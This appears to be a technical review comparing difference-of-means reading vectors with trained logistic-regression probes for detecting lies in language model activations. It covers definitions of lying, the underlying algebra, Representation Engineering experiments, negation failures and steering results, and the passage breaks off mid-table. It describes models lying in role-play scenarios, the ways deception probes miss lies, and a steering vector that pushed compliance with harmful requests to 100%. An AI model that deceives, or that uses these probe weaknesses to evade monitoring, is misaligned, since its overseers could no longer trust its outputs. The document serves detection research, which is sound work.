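# Difference-of-means reading vectors and trained classifiers for detecting deception in language model activations

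## What the two kinds of detector compute

A deception probe is a small detector that reads a language model's internal state while the model processes or produces text, and returns a number intended to be higher when the model is lying. Probes are attractive partly because they take little compute. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) points out that a linear probe needs one dot product per response and no extra run of the model. It might also catch a lie that leaves no trace in the visible text.

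A template detector averages the model's internal states separately over honest and deceptive examples, then scores a new state by where it falls relative to the two averages. A trained classifier, usually logistic regression, adjusts a set of weights to separate the labelled honest examples from the deceptive ones. In their common forms, both methods produce a direction in a space of several thousand dimensions and a cutoff along it, but they find the direction differently.

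### Activations, layers and tokens

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A series of layers then updates each token's vector, mixing in information from the tokens before it. The vector for one token after one layer is called an activation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studies Llama 2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. A sentence of 20 tokens therefore produces 640 activations in this model, and anyone building a probe has to choose which of them to use.

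Early layers tend to hold grammar and local word sense, and middle and later layers more abstract content, so most probes read near the middle. There is less agreement on which token to read. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, chose theirs by experiment. They ran a model on a prompt ending in a true statement and on the same prompt with one city name changed to make the statement false. They then swapped single activations from the first run into the second to find the positions where a swap shifted the model's true-or-false answer. One group of influential positions covered the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. They read the full stop because activations at the last word sometimes clustered by the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or not. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation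 Engineering for Large-Language Models*, describe another technique, which ends the prompt with an unfinished sentence about the amount of some concept in the text and reads the final token. This technique often extracts its direction by principal components instead of by subtracting averages.

A free-form answer has no obvious token of this kind. Al Zami and colleagues therefore average over all $T$ tokens of the response:

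$$x = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$$

where $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$. For a detector whose score is a dot product, it makes no difference whether one averages the activations and then scores the average, or scores every token and then averages the scores. Either way a short lie gets diluted. If 5 tokens out of 100 carry the signal, the response's score moves by a twentieth of what those tokens would show alone, and whatever the other 95 have in common, such as tone or stock phrasing, counts for more.

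The usual justification for looking for a direction is the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode concepts as directions in activation space. The weak version, that they encode some concepts this way, has a good deal of support. Braun considers the strong version, that they encode all or nearly all concepts this way, almost certainly false for models of this type. Deception may therefore not have a direction of its own.

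### False statements, lies and deception

Whether a model's false statement is a lie depends on what the model believes. Al Zami and colleagues take their definition from Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four openly available models. Under this definition, a model lies when it asserts something it believes to be false, and its belief is what it consistently asserts when under no pressure to lie. For example, a model that always says the capital of Australia is Sydney is mistaken, but it would be lying if it answered "Canberra" in ordinary conversation and "Sydney" only when its operator's instructions gave it a reason to mislead.

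Philosophers make much the same distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, a person lies only if they state something they believe to be false, so nobody can lie by omission. The standard definition also requires an intention to deceive, though *Lying and Deception* reports that several philosophers now dispute this requirement. The dispute matters here because many datasets instruct a model to answer falsely, and a user who gave that instruction is not deceived by the answer. The answer still counts as a lie if the definition requires only a statement the speaker believes to be false.

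Deception covers more than lying. The philosopher Joseph Ellin also includes true but misleading statements, actions that convey a false impression, and deliberately withholding information from someone who then draws a false conclusion (*Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*). *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) similarly defines deception in language models as a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate facts in order to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) treats withholding information as deceptive only where the evidence supports an attempt to create or preserve a materially false impression, so protecting private data or openly declining to answer does not count as deception.

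Labeling a statement as false requires knowing the facts, labeling it as a lie requires knowing what the model believes, and labeling it as deception requires knowing the model's aim as well. Belief and aim are both hard to establish. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, which the paper defines as systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to accomplish something.

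A model that is lying may also lie about what it believes, so researchers usually find out what it believes in one conversation and assume that the belief carries over to another. But a prompt can change the belief. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very difficult to talk Gemini out of the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They think the plain instruction changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest answer, even though it contradicts what Gemini says elsewhere.

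A model's aims are even harder to determine. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a test prompt that cast it as a secret service agent who had to hide a security breach from the President. The model gave the false assurance, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. It is unclear whether anything in the model at that moment corresponded to an attempt to fool someone. The same is true of a model that developers have fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice. Its wrong answers could be a trained reflex, closer to an opossum playing dead than to a poker player's bluff.

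Settling for known falsehoods, as Liars' Bench does, removes the need to label aims but not the need to establish what the model believes. Some of the most careful work on probe directions uses even easier data. Marks and Tegmark study factual statements that the model merely reads, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and explicitly set aside dishonest expressions of opinion and compliance with a request to answer incorrectly. A direction that separates their true statements from their false ones tracks the truth of a text, and may or may not also track the model's own lies.

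### Template detectors

Let $x$ be an activation, from one token or averaged over a response. Let $\mu_D$ be the average activation over the deceptive training examples and $\mu_H$ the average over the honest ones. The difference of means, also called the mass-mean direction, is

$$d = \mu_D - \mu_H$$

and the simplest template detector projects the new activation onto it:

$$s(x) = d\cdot x = \sum_j d_j x_j .$$

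A higher score means an input is more like the deceptive examples. Marks and Tegmark subtract false from true, so in their work a higher score means an input is more like the true examples. When the training data consist of contrast pairs, which are inputs that differ only in the property of interest, averaging the differences within pairs gives the same $d$ however the examples are paired. Al Zami and colleagues divide $d$ by its length, and Marks and Tegmark pass the score through an S-shaped function to get a number between 0 and 1. Neither step changes how the detector ranks examples. Marks and Tegmark also define a variant that corrects for the covariance of the data.

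A second option is cosine similarity to a stored pattern $p$, which may be $\mu_D$, $d$ or some other saved vector:

$$\cos(x,p) = \frac{x\cdot p}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}.$$

The cosine runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the angle between the two vectors. Doubling every number in $x$ doubles the projection but leaves the cosine unchanged.

The third option stores both averages and assigns $x$ to whichever is nearer. This looks like a different method and is not. Write $m = \tfrac12(\mu_D+\mu_H)$ for the midpoint between the averages. Expanding the squared distances, the $\lVert x\rVert^2$ terms cancel:

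$$\lVert x-\mu_H\rVert^2 - \lVert x-\mu_D\rVert^2 = 2\,x\cdot(\mu_D-\mu_H) - \left(\lVert\mu_D\rVert^2 - \lVert\mu_H\rVert^2\right).$$

The last bracket factors as $(\mu_D-\mu_H)\cdot(\mu_D+\mu_H) = 2\,d\cdot m$, which leaves

$$\lVert x-\mu_H\rVert^2 - \lVert x-\mu_D\rVert^2 = 2\,(d\cdot x - d\cdot m).$$

The left side is positive exactly when $x$ is nearer the deceptive average, and the right side is positive exactly when the projection of $x$ exceeds that of the midpoint. Choosing the nearer average is therefore the same as projecting onto the difference of means and thresholding at the midpoint. Braun scales the projection so that the midpoint is at 0 and the two averages are at −1 and +1.

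The equivalence holds for straight-line distance and two averages. Picking the average with the higher cosine similarity is equivalent to projecting onto the difference of the two averages after scaling each to length 1, with the threshold at zero. With three or more stored averages, the boundary between "honest" and "deceptive" can bend, in which case no single direction reproduces it.

### Logistic regression

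Logistic regression also computes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, and converts it into a probability:

$$P(\text{deceptive}\mid x) = \sigma(w\cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The weights $w$ and the offset $b$ come from minimizing a loss over $n$ training examples, with $y_i = +1$ for a deceptive example and $y_i=-1$ for an honest one:

$$L(w,b) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

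The first term is large when an example falls far on the wrong side of the boundary and close to zero when it falls far on the right side. The second term is the L2 penalty, which grows with the size of the weights and is scaled by a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher picks. Without the penalty, the problem often has no solution, because a few hundred examples in a space of 4,096 dimensions are usually separable. Once some $w$ and $b$ put every example on its correct side, doubling both always lowers the first term, so the weights grow without limit.

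By default, the classifier labels an activation "deceptive" when $w\cdot x+b$ is above zero, so it too uses a projection and a threshold. But $d$ depends on the training data only through two averages, whereas each example can affect $w$ individually, and those near the boundary affect it most. The penalty controls the angle between $w$ and $d$. With equal numbers of honest and deceptive examples, a very large $\lambda$ shrinks $w$ toward zero and turns its direction toward the difference of means.

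### A worked example

In an example where each activation has two numbers, the honest training examples are $(0,0)$ and $(2,0)$, with average $(1,0)$. The deceptive ones are $(2,2)$ and $(4,2)$, with average $(3,2)$. The difference of means is $d=(2,2)$, and the midpoint between the averages is $(2,1)$. The cutoff is the midpoint's dot product with $d$, which is $2\times2+2\times1=6$.

Fitting logistic regression to the same four points with $\lambda=0.1$ gives $w\approx(0.654,\,1.353)$ and $b\approx-2.660$. The classifier weights the second number about twice as heavily as the first because, within each class, the first varies a good deal and the second is constant.

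| New activation | Projection onto $d$ (cutoff 6) | Squared distance to honest / deceptive average | Template decision | $w\cdot x+b$ | Logistic probability | Logistic decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (2, 3) | 10 | 10 / 2 | deceptive | 2.71 | 0.94 | deceptive |
| B = (3.5, 0) | 7 | 6.25 / 4.25 | deceptive | −0.37 | 0.41 | honest |

The distances for B differ by 2, which matches the algebra because B's projection clears the cutoff by 1 and the difference should be twice that margin. The two kinds of detector agree on A but disagree on B, which is high on the first number and zero on the second. Four training points are too few to show which detector is right. If lying really changes the second number, logistic regression is right. If that number just happened to be constant in a small sample, the template detector is more likely to be right. Raising $\lambda$ to 10 moves the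 logistic regression weights to about $(0.046,\,0.048)$, almost parallel to $d$, and B is then classified as "deceptive".

B also shows that cosine similarity ignores a vector's length. B lies on the same ray from the origin as the honest average $(1,0)$, so both have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with $d$, although B's projection is 7 and the honest average's is 2.

### Ranking and thresholds

The most common measure of a detector's performance is its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen deceptive example above a randomly chosen honest one. With $n_D$ deceptive and $n_H$ honest examples, this is the share of all $n_D\times n_H$ pairs that the detector ranks correctly, counting ties as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, the detector ranks honest examples above deceptive ones more often than the reverse. On one Liars' Bench dataset, Al Zami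 and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.936 from a logistic regression probe at layer 40 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, but 0.109 from a probe trained the same way at layer 20.

The probe's AUROC of 0.936 should be compared with the scores of random directions, because activations from a single dataset fall into clusters, and a random direction may happen to line up with them. Al Zami and colleagues therefore scored 1,000 random directions on the same examples and took the range that holds the central 95% of their AUROCs. On this dataset at layer 40, the top of that range was 0.926, 0.01 below the probe's AUROC.

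AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a working detector needs one. The false-positive rate is the share of honest answers that score above the threshold, and recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of lies that do. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of honest answers left unflagged, so a detector that flags nothing scores 0.5. Since almost everything a deployed model writes is presumably honest, even a modest false-positive rate would produce many more false alarms than real detections. Evaluations therefore often fix that rate at about 1% and report the recall.

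The two measures can give very different results, as the dataset just mentioned shows. In this dataset, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions that they have been shown to be able to answer. Liars' Bench sets its cutoff so that a probe flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. The layer-40 probe had an AUROC of 0.936, but at that cutoff it flagged none of the 139 lies.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most lies at a fixed cutoff, for two reasons. First, all the scores in a dataset may be lower than those of ordinary answers. If its honest answers score 0, 1 and 2, its lies score 3, 4 and 5, and the cutoff from ordinary conversation is 6, then the AUROC is 1 but recall is zero. Setting the cutoff on the dataset's own honest answers would fix this, but not the second problem, in which a few honest answers outscore every lie. If 2 of 100 honest answers score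 above every lie and the other 98 score below every lie, the AUROC is 0.98, yet a cutoff that flags only 1 of the 100 catches no lies. Both problems seem to matter in practice. Even with cutoffs set at 1% of each dataset's own honest answers, none of the six detectors that Al Zami and colleagues compared this way caught half of the lies on any model.

### Three tests of a direction

A detector can score well for reasons unrelated to lying when it is tested on held-out examples from the dataset used to build it, so comparing the two families requires harder tests. The most practical is transfer, in which researchers build the detector on one dataset, run it unchanged on others that contain different kinds of lie, and average the results. Transfer matches real use, where nobody will have labelled examples of the lies the detector needs to catch.

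A direction may separate lies from honest answers even if the model does not use it to produce either. Steering tests whether the model uses the direction by replacing the activation $x$ with $x + c\,d$ or $x + c\,w$ while the model runs, and checking whether the output changes as $c$ grows. The direction that classifies better does not necessarily have the larger effect on the output.

Detectors can also pick up spurious correlates, which are features that accompany deception in the training data but are not deception itself. If most of the lies in a training set contain the word "not", a detector of negation will look like a detector of lies until someone tests it on honest statements that contain "not". Al Zami and colleagues list cases from earlier work in which probes had responded to negation, the probability of the text, scenarios that merely involve deception, and style. Averaging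 does not prevent this, because any feature that differs between the two groups of examples also differs between their averages.

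## Honesty reading vectors from contrasting instructions

The reading-vector approach to lie detection comes from Zou, Phan and colleagues' *Representation Engineering* (2023). Other researchers had already looked for directions that track truth. Zou and colleagues developed a general method for finding directions, applied it to properties as different as honesty, happiness and memorized text, and tested whether the directions could change a model's output as well as classify its activations. They call the method Linear Artificial Tomography, by analogy with brain scanning. A researcher shows the model stimuli, records its activations and fits a simple linear model to them.

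The recipe has one version for concepts and another for functions. A concept is a property of a text, such as the happiness of the scene it describes, and researchers extract it with the unfinished-sentence prompt described earlier. A function is something the model does, such as lying or seeking power. To extract a function, researchers record the model's activations under an instruction that calls for the behaviour and again under one that calls for its opposite or leaves it out. Zou and colleagues treat honesty as a function.

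### Extracting the vector

To create the stimuli for honesty, Zou and colleagues take true statements from a dataset by Azaria and Mitchell and place each one in two chats as the model's reply. Before the reply, the user tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world in one chat, and a dishonest person in the other.

They then cut the reply off after its first token, its second token and so on, and record the activation at the last remaining token each time. A 10-token statement therefore yields 10 contrast pairs per layer. Within each pair, only the instruction differs. They read every token because a model has to carry out the function each time it produces a token. After "The capital of France is", for example, an honest speaker and a dishonest one would continue differently, so the activation at "is" may reflect which continuation the model is preparing.

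For pair $i$, the difference between the two activations is

$$\delta_i = h_i^{\text{honest}} - h_i^{\text{dishonest}}.$$

Zou and colleagues scale each difference to length 1, flip the sign of every other one, and run principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first principal component is the reading vector $v$. Its sign is arbitrary, so they set it using labels. They compute a separate vector for each layer and score every token at that layer by the dot product $v\cdot h$. Between 5 and 128 examples are typically enough. A high score indicates honesty, which is the opposite of the convention for the difference of means defined earlier, where the vector points toward deception.

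The procedure needs no labels marking which texts are honest, so Zou and colleagues describe it as unsupervised. It is unsupervised only in a limited sense, because the instruction already identifies the honest member of each pair, and someone had to know which statements were true in order to select them.

The training data also contain no false statements, since even the reply attributed to the model under the dishonest instruction is true. The vector might therefore capture a readiness to say something false, or a trace of the word "dishonest" a few tokens earlier. Later experiments found this kind of shortcut in training data built from instructions.

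### When the first component matches the difference of means

The method depends on the alternating signs because PCA normally begins by subtracting the average of its inputs. If every difference ran from dishonest to honest, this subtraction would remove what the differences have in common. panda-guard's *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.repe_utils.rep_readers* (2024), a third-party adaptation of the code that accompanied *Representation Engineering*, performs the subtraction explicitly.

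Let $m$ be the average of the $n$ differences and $\Sigma$ their covariance. Their second moment is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i\delta_i^{\top} = m\,m^{\top} + \Sigma .$$

Without sign changes, PCA works on $\Sigma$ alone. Reversing half the signs brings the average close to zero, so the subtraction removes almost nothing. It leaves each product $\delta_i\delta_i^{\top}$ unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. PCA then works on nearly the whole of $m\,m^{\top}+\Sigma$ and picks the unit vector $v$ that maximizes

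$$(v\cdot m)^2 + v^{\top}\Sigma\, v .$$

The first term is largest when $v$ is parallel to $m$, and the second is largest when $v$ is parallel to the direction along which the differences vary most. The reading vector is therefore close to the difference of means only if the first term dominates, which roughly requires $\lVert m\rVert^2$ to be well above the variance of the differences along any other single direction.

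Suppose the differences are $(2,1)$, $(2,1)$, $(2,-1)$ and $(2,-1)$, with average $(2,0)$. Reversing the first and third gives an average of zero, a variance of 4 along the first coordinate and a variance of 1 along the second. The first component is $(1,0)$, which is the direction of the average. If the second coordinates are 3 and −3 instead, the variances are 4 and 9, and the first component becomes $(0,1)$, at right angles to the average. Without the reversals, it would be $(0,1)$ in both cases, since the first coordinate never varies. (Scaling to length 1 would not affect this example, because the four differences in each set are equally long.)

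Variation across pairs does little harm when it is spread over thousands of dimensions, because no single direction collects much of it. A single strong irrelevant feature is more harmful, because if it varies from pair to pair without favouring either side, it cancels out of $m$ but still adds to $\Sigma$. Contrast pairs limit this problem, since two inputs that differ by one word should differ in much the same way each time.

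Random pairings offer less protection against superficial features. Zou and colleagues used them to extract a truthfulness direction from a few question-and-answer examples, and found that a small fraction of runs could be much less accurate than the average. They attribute this to samples that happened to contain superficial features, which the first principal component then captured.

Some implementations drop the alternating signs. *EasySteer* (2025), a steering framework, offers two versions. One subtracts each pair's midpoint from both members, producing $+\delta_i/2$ and $-\delta_i/2$, whose average is exactly zero. The other applies PCA to the raw differences, which loses the part they share if the software subtracts their average.

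*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) criticizes PCA using an ideal case in which every pair differs by the same vector. The average recovers that vector exactly, but PCA cannot find it because the differences do not vary. PCA would recover it too if the signs of the differences alternated. In real data on corrigibility, meaning a model's willingness to accept correction, Im and Li also found that the PCA direction failed to separate the two classes, which differed along a direction nearly at right angles to it. But their formula for the PCA method leaves out the sign changes, so the result may not apply to the original recipe.

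Many researchers now take the average, which avoids the issue. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), a particle-physics paper that uses the technique, describes the difference of means as the most common way to build a steering vector in language models.

### Lie detection results

On held-out examples, the honesty vector separated activations under the honest instruction from those under the dishonest one with over 90% accuracy. This shows that the vector generalizes to new statements, but not that it detects lies, because a vector that detected only which instruction was given would do equally well.

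Zou and colleagues then tested prompts that give the model a reason to lie without telling it to. They plotted the scores of Vicuna-33B-Uncensored, an openly available chat model, at every layer over the first 40 tokens of its answers to two scenarios. In the first, the model has copied a friend's homework and says it would admit this to the teacher. In the second, it has killed someone and does not want to get caught, and it says it would tell the police it acted in self-defence. The second plot shows visibly more dishonesty. But the answers also differ in subject, and a vector that responded to violence or crime would produce the same contrast.

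The lie detector itself adds up the scores from the middle 20 layers, where the vectors worked best, and reverses the sign:

$$\text{lie score at token } t = -\sum_{\ell} v_\ell\cdot h_{\ell,t}.$$

In one test, the model plays a student who had a D− and has thrown out the teacher's gradebook. The teacher asks all the students to report their own grades. The model first says it would report the D−. When the user asks what it would do if it had to avoid a bad grade, it says it would claim a B+ and adds that this is a lie. The detector gives the second answer a higher score.

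The score also rose in places where the output only discussed lying. In the honest answer, the detector flagged a remark that it may be tempting to lie and "say that I did better". In the other answer, it flagged a comment about which grade would raise suspicion. Zou and colleagues conclude that the detector picks up activity associated with the act of lying as well as lies themselves. Their immorality detector similarly responded to the words "use the gun" in a harmless answer, and they suggest that it may not reliably track intent.

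The B+ answer may not be a lie. The model tells the user what it would say to the teacher and openly calls it false, so it may not have asserted anything it believes is false. The same is true of the story about the police. A detector that responds to the topic of lying would score well on these examples, but it would also raise false alarms whenever an honest model explained a fraud or summarized a detective novel.

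For the D− in the honest answer, the model gave D a probability of only 39.8%, with 37.3% for C and a little over 11% each for A and B. Zou and colleagues take this as a sign of potential dishonesty that the final text hides. They may be right, but the sign is visible in the output probabilities without any probe.

Zou and colleagues also report that the detector responds to hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up, often without any sign that it knows they are false. That would be useful in a general warning system. It also suggests that the vector tracks something broader than a model saying what it believes to be false. Outside the instructed examples, the evidence for the lie detector consists of individual conversations, and Zou and colleagues leave a comprehensive evaluation to future research.

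### Steering toward honesty

Zou and colleagues also used the honesty vectors for steering. They asked a model for a fact about the world, and it replied that Mount Everest is the highest mountain. When they subtracted the vectors from its activations, the model said the highest mountain was in the United States. When they instead prompted the model to lie and added the vectors, it again named Everest.

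"Representation Engineering" says that adding the vectors produced honest statements in all cases, but it shows only a few conversations. A success rate over many questions would be more informative, especially alongside a control that adds a random vector of the same size. The paper does include such a control for memorization. LLaMA-2-13B completed 89.3% of a set of famous quotations word for word. Subtracting a memorization vector cut this to 47.6%, while a vector with its numbers shuffled left it at 85.4%. The Everest example has no comparable control, so a large enough push in many other directions might also have produced a false answer.

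TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, provides better numbers. The standard multiple-choice test scores the answer the model gives the highest probability. For this experiment, Zou and colleagues extracted new vectors from ordinary instruction-following data, using "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer" as the contrasting prompts. Adding these reading vectors raised LLaMA-2-Chat-7B's accuracy from 31.0% to 34.1% and the 13B model's from 35.9% to 42.4%. Prompting the models to be more truthful did not improve accuracy.

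A method that takes more than three times as much computation did much better, raising accuracy to 47.9% and 54.0%. It runs each question under both prompts and adds the difference computed for that question, which Zou and colleagues call a contrast vector. A reading vector pushes every activation the same way whatever the question, and they suggest that this limits its use for control. The instructions apparently shift the model's activations by different amounts, or in different directions, on different questions, and a single stored direction keeps only what those shifts have in common.

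Even a large steering effect would not prove that a vector's label is correct. When Zou and colleagues added a happiness vector to LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, its compliance with harmful requests went from 0% to 100%. The vector affected whether the model refused, although nothing about how they extracted it would have suggested calling it a refusal direction.

### Four tests and a comparison on utility

Zou and colleagues propose four kinds of experiment for judging a direction:

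- **Correlation** asks whether scores along the direction predict the property, both on data like the training set and on different data.
- **Manipulation** is the steering test described earlier, with the direction either added or subtracted. A change in behaviour is evidence of a causal effect.
- **Termination** removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction, $h' = h - \frac{h\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v$, and measures how far performance drops. A drop suggests that the model needed this activity, much as a lesion study does in neuroscience.
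- **Recovery** removes the property from the model completely and then puts back only the identified activity. If performance returns, that activity was sufficient.

They used the first three to compare five ways of finding a direction in LLaMA-2-Chat-13B for the utility of everyday scenarios, not for deception. Utility here means roughly how pleasant a scenario is for the person involved. The data were pairs of scenarios, one better than the other, from ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgements.

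In the manipulation test, the model wrote 40 more tokens for each of 250 scenarios cut off in the middle, once with the direction added and once with it subtracted. A separate sentiment classifier then checked whether the continuation with the direction added was more positive than the other.

| Method | How it builds the direction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Weights trained to separate high- and low-utility scenarios | Most accurate classifier, but little or no effect on the model's behaviour |
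| Prompt difference | Activation for "Love" minus activation for "Hate" | Strong at classification and manipulation, but removing it caused no noticeable drop |
| PCA | First component of unlabelled activations | Substantial effect in all three tests |
| K-means | Difference between the centres of two clusters found without labels | Substantial effect in all three tests |
| Difference of means | Average of high-utility activations minus average of low-utility ones | Best overall |

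The logistic regression result matters most for comparing reading vectors with trained classifiers, because the direction that classified best was nearly useless for steering.

The termination test, however, favours the difference of means for an algebraic reason. The gap between the two class averages is $d$ itself, so removing $d$ from every activation makes the averages identical on the training data. Removing the logistic regression weights $w$ leaves part of the gap unless $w$ and $d$ are parallel. In the earlier four-point example, with $d=(2,2)$ and $w\approx(0.654,\,1.353)$, about a third of the gap remains. A smaller drop after removing $w$ may therefore mean only that the model can still use the rest of the class difference. The model may also hold the same information along other directions, which could explain the result for "Love" minus "Hate".

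The length of a vector also complicates the manipulation test. Im and Li show a case in which a classifier's weights point in nearly the right direction but are far too short to move one class onto the other. In their experiments on a 7B Llama chat model, they chose the best multiplier for each method from values between 0.5 and 3. The difference of means still gave the highest accuracy on all seven behaviours they tested, none of which was lying. It reached 90% on corrigibility, compared with 82% for the classifier's weights, and 80% on self-awareness, compared with 36%. This supports the steering half of the utility result, although a larger multiplier might have helped the classifier.

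Deception is probably a harder case than utility. When Zou and colleagues ran PCA on raw activations from the utility scenarios, the first component accounted for much more of the variance than any other, so pleasantness was already the most prominent difference in the data. Averaging those activations, clustering them or taking their first component therefore gives much the same result. Lying may not stand out in this way from the topic, tone and wording of an answer. The effect of steering is also harder to score for deception. A sentiment classifier can recognize a more cheerful continuation, but a false answer from a steered model could be a lie, a mistake or the result of a damaged activation.

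## True and false statements: why the two directions differ

Experiments on factual statements can show why the difference of means and logistic regression produce different directions from the same labelled activations, and what each direction responds to. They cannot establish that a detector catches lies, because a false statement is not necessarily deceptive.

### Negation as a test

Azaria and Mitchell, whose true statements Zou and colleagues reused, trained classifiers on true and false statements about several topics. The classifiers were small neural networks with three hidden layers, which can fit more complicated boundaries than logistic regression can. They did fairly well on a topic left out of the training data. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt them for LLaMA 30b, a 60-layer model, and tested them on sentences containing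 a negation, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, extra training | Companies | Negated companies | Negated companies, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.826 | 0.408 | 0.526 | 0.722 | 0.555 | 0.567 |
| 56 | 0.821 | 0.373 | 0.568 | 0.766 | 0.460 | 0.629 |
| 52 | 0.810 | 0.373 | 0.601 | 0.742 | 0.431 | 0.596 |

The numbers are accuracies. About half the negated statements are true, so guessing would score roughly 0.5, and five of the six classifiers trained only on statements without negation did worse than that. A classifier that ignored the negation would get nearly every answer wrong. At layer 52, where accuracy on the original facts was 0.81, such a classifier would score about 0.19 on the negated ones. The actual score was 0.373, so the negation had some effect, but too little to raise accuracy to chance.

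For the extra training, Levinstein and Herrmann added the original version of every negated fact, along with 550 labelled negations of statements about companies. Accuracy on negated facts rose only to between 0.526 and 0.601. They conclude that the classifiers had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth only in the training data. This is convincing for the first set of classifiers but less so for the second, because the 550 negated statements were added to more than 16,000 others and made up only about 3% of the training data. A larger share of negations might have raised accuracy further.

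The language model may also cause some of the errors, because a classifier cannot detect a truth value that the model never computed. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) cites several earlier findings that language models mishandle negation in reasoning and in factual prediction.

### Datasets that separate truth from its correlates

Marks and Tegmark studied the negation problem with simpler data. They wanted statements that their LLaMA-2 models would almost certainly understand. Some datasets follow a single template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" or "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'", and each of these has a companion in which every statement contains "not". Other datasets contain comparisons of numbers, or pairs of statements about cities joined with "and" or "or".

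They tried to keep truth from correlating with anything else in the statements. To pair a city with a false country, they sampled countries in proportion to how often each appeared in the true statements. Otherwise, most statements ending in "China" would have been true, because China has many large cities. In the "and" dataset, each half is true with probability $1/\sqrt2$, independently of the other, so the whole statement is true half the time.

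True statements also tend to be more probable text. In LLaMA-2-70B, truth correlates with the log probability the model assigns to the text at 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for Spanish translations. For negated statements, the correlations are negative, at −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for translations. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model's most probable country is France. A detector that had learned to recognize probable text would therefore fail on the negated statements. As a further control, Marks and Tegmark built *likely*, a dataset of 10,000 pieces of nonfactual text that end in either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable.

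When the activations were plotted along their first two principal components, true and false statements formed separate groups. In LLaMA-2-13B, however, the direction from false to true sometimes differed between a dataset and its negation. For the cities data, the two directions were nearly opposite in early layers, at right angles somewhat later, and aligned later still.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that two features are involved. One is truth. The other is something like close association, in the sense that "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated. Association goes with truth in "Beijing is in China" and against it in "Beijing is not in China". Let $t$ and $c$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 for truth and close association. The true-minus-false differences for the two datasets are then

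$$d_{\text{plain}} = a\,t + b\,c, \qquad d_{\text{negated}} = a\,t - b\,c,$$

where $a$ and $b$ give the strength of each feature. The cosine between them is

$$\frac{a^2-b^2}{a^2+b^2}.$$

When association is much stronger than truth, this value is close to −1, and a detector built on plain statements ranks negated ones backwards. It is 0 when the two are equally strong and approaches 1 as truth becomes much stronger. The progression across layers is consistent with the model representing the association first and the truth of the sentence later. It could also explain the below-chance scores in Levinstein and Herrmann's table, though their classifiers read late layers of a different model.

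The same algebra shows why training on both datasets helps. With equal numbers of plain and negated statements, the difference of means over the combined data is the average of the two differences, in which the association term cancels, leaving $a\,t$. Logistic regression is also less likely to use association once association no longer predicts the label. A later method by Bürger and colleagues uses separate directions for truth and polarity (whether a statement is affirmative or negated).

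Larger models seemed to need less of this help. In LLaMA-2-13B, true statements separated from false ones in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons, but in the 70B model both kinds separated along a shared direction.

### Similar accuracy, different effects

Marks and Tegmark built probes from five training sets: statements about cities, those statements plus their negations, "larger than" comparisons, both "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons, and the *likely* text. They compared the difference of means with logistic regression and with contrast-consistent search (CCS), an unsupervised method that looks for a direction along which statements with opposite truth values are far apart.

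The difference of means was about as accurate as the other methods, including on datasets it was not built from. Probes built on *likely* text did not classify true and false statements accurately, so these models' representation of truth is not just a representation of how probable the text is.

This supports the difference of means less than it may seem to. In Marks and Tegmark's tidy datasets, nearly all the information about truth that a linear probe could use lay in the few directions along which the activations varied most. Most reasonable methods will find a difference that prominent, as with pleasantness in the utility data. Marks and Tegmark also found that many of their training sets did not determine the best threshold, so a direction that transfers well may still need a new threshold on new data.

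The methods differed much more when used to change the model's answers. Marks and Tegmark gave the model a prompt with several Spanish translations, all labelled TRUE or FALSE except the last. They then added a truth direction to the activations at the end of the unlabelled translation, across several layers, and measured how much the gap between the probabilities of TRUE and FALSE changed.

An effect of 0 means no change. An effect of 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE with as much confidence as it normally gives to true ones. They also ran the experiment in the opposite direction, by subtracting the vector from true statements. The 2023 version of the paper reports these effects for two models with 13 billion parameters:

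| Training data | Method | LLaMA-13B, false to true | LLaMA-13B, true to false | LLaMA-2-13B, false to true | LLaMA-2-13B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
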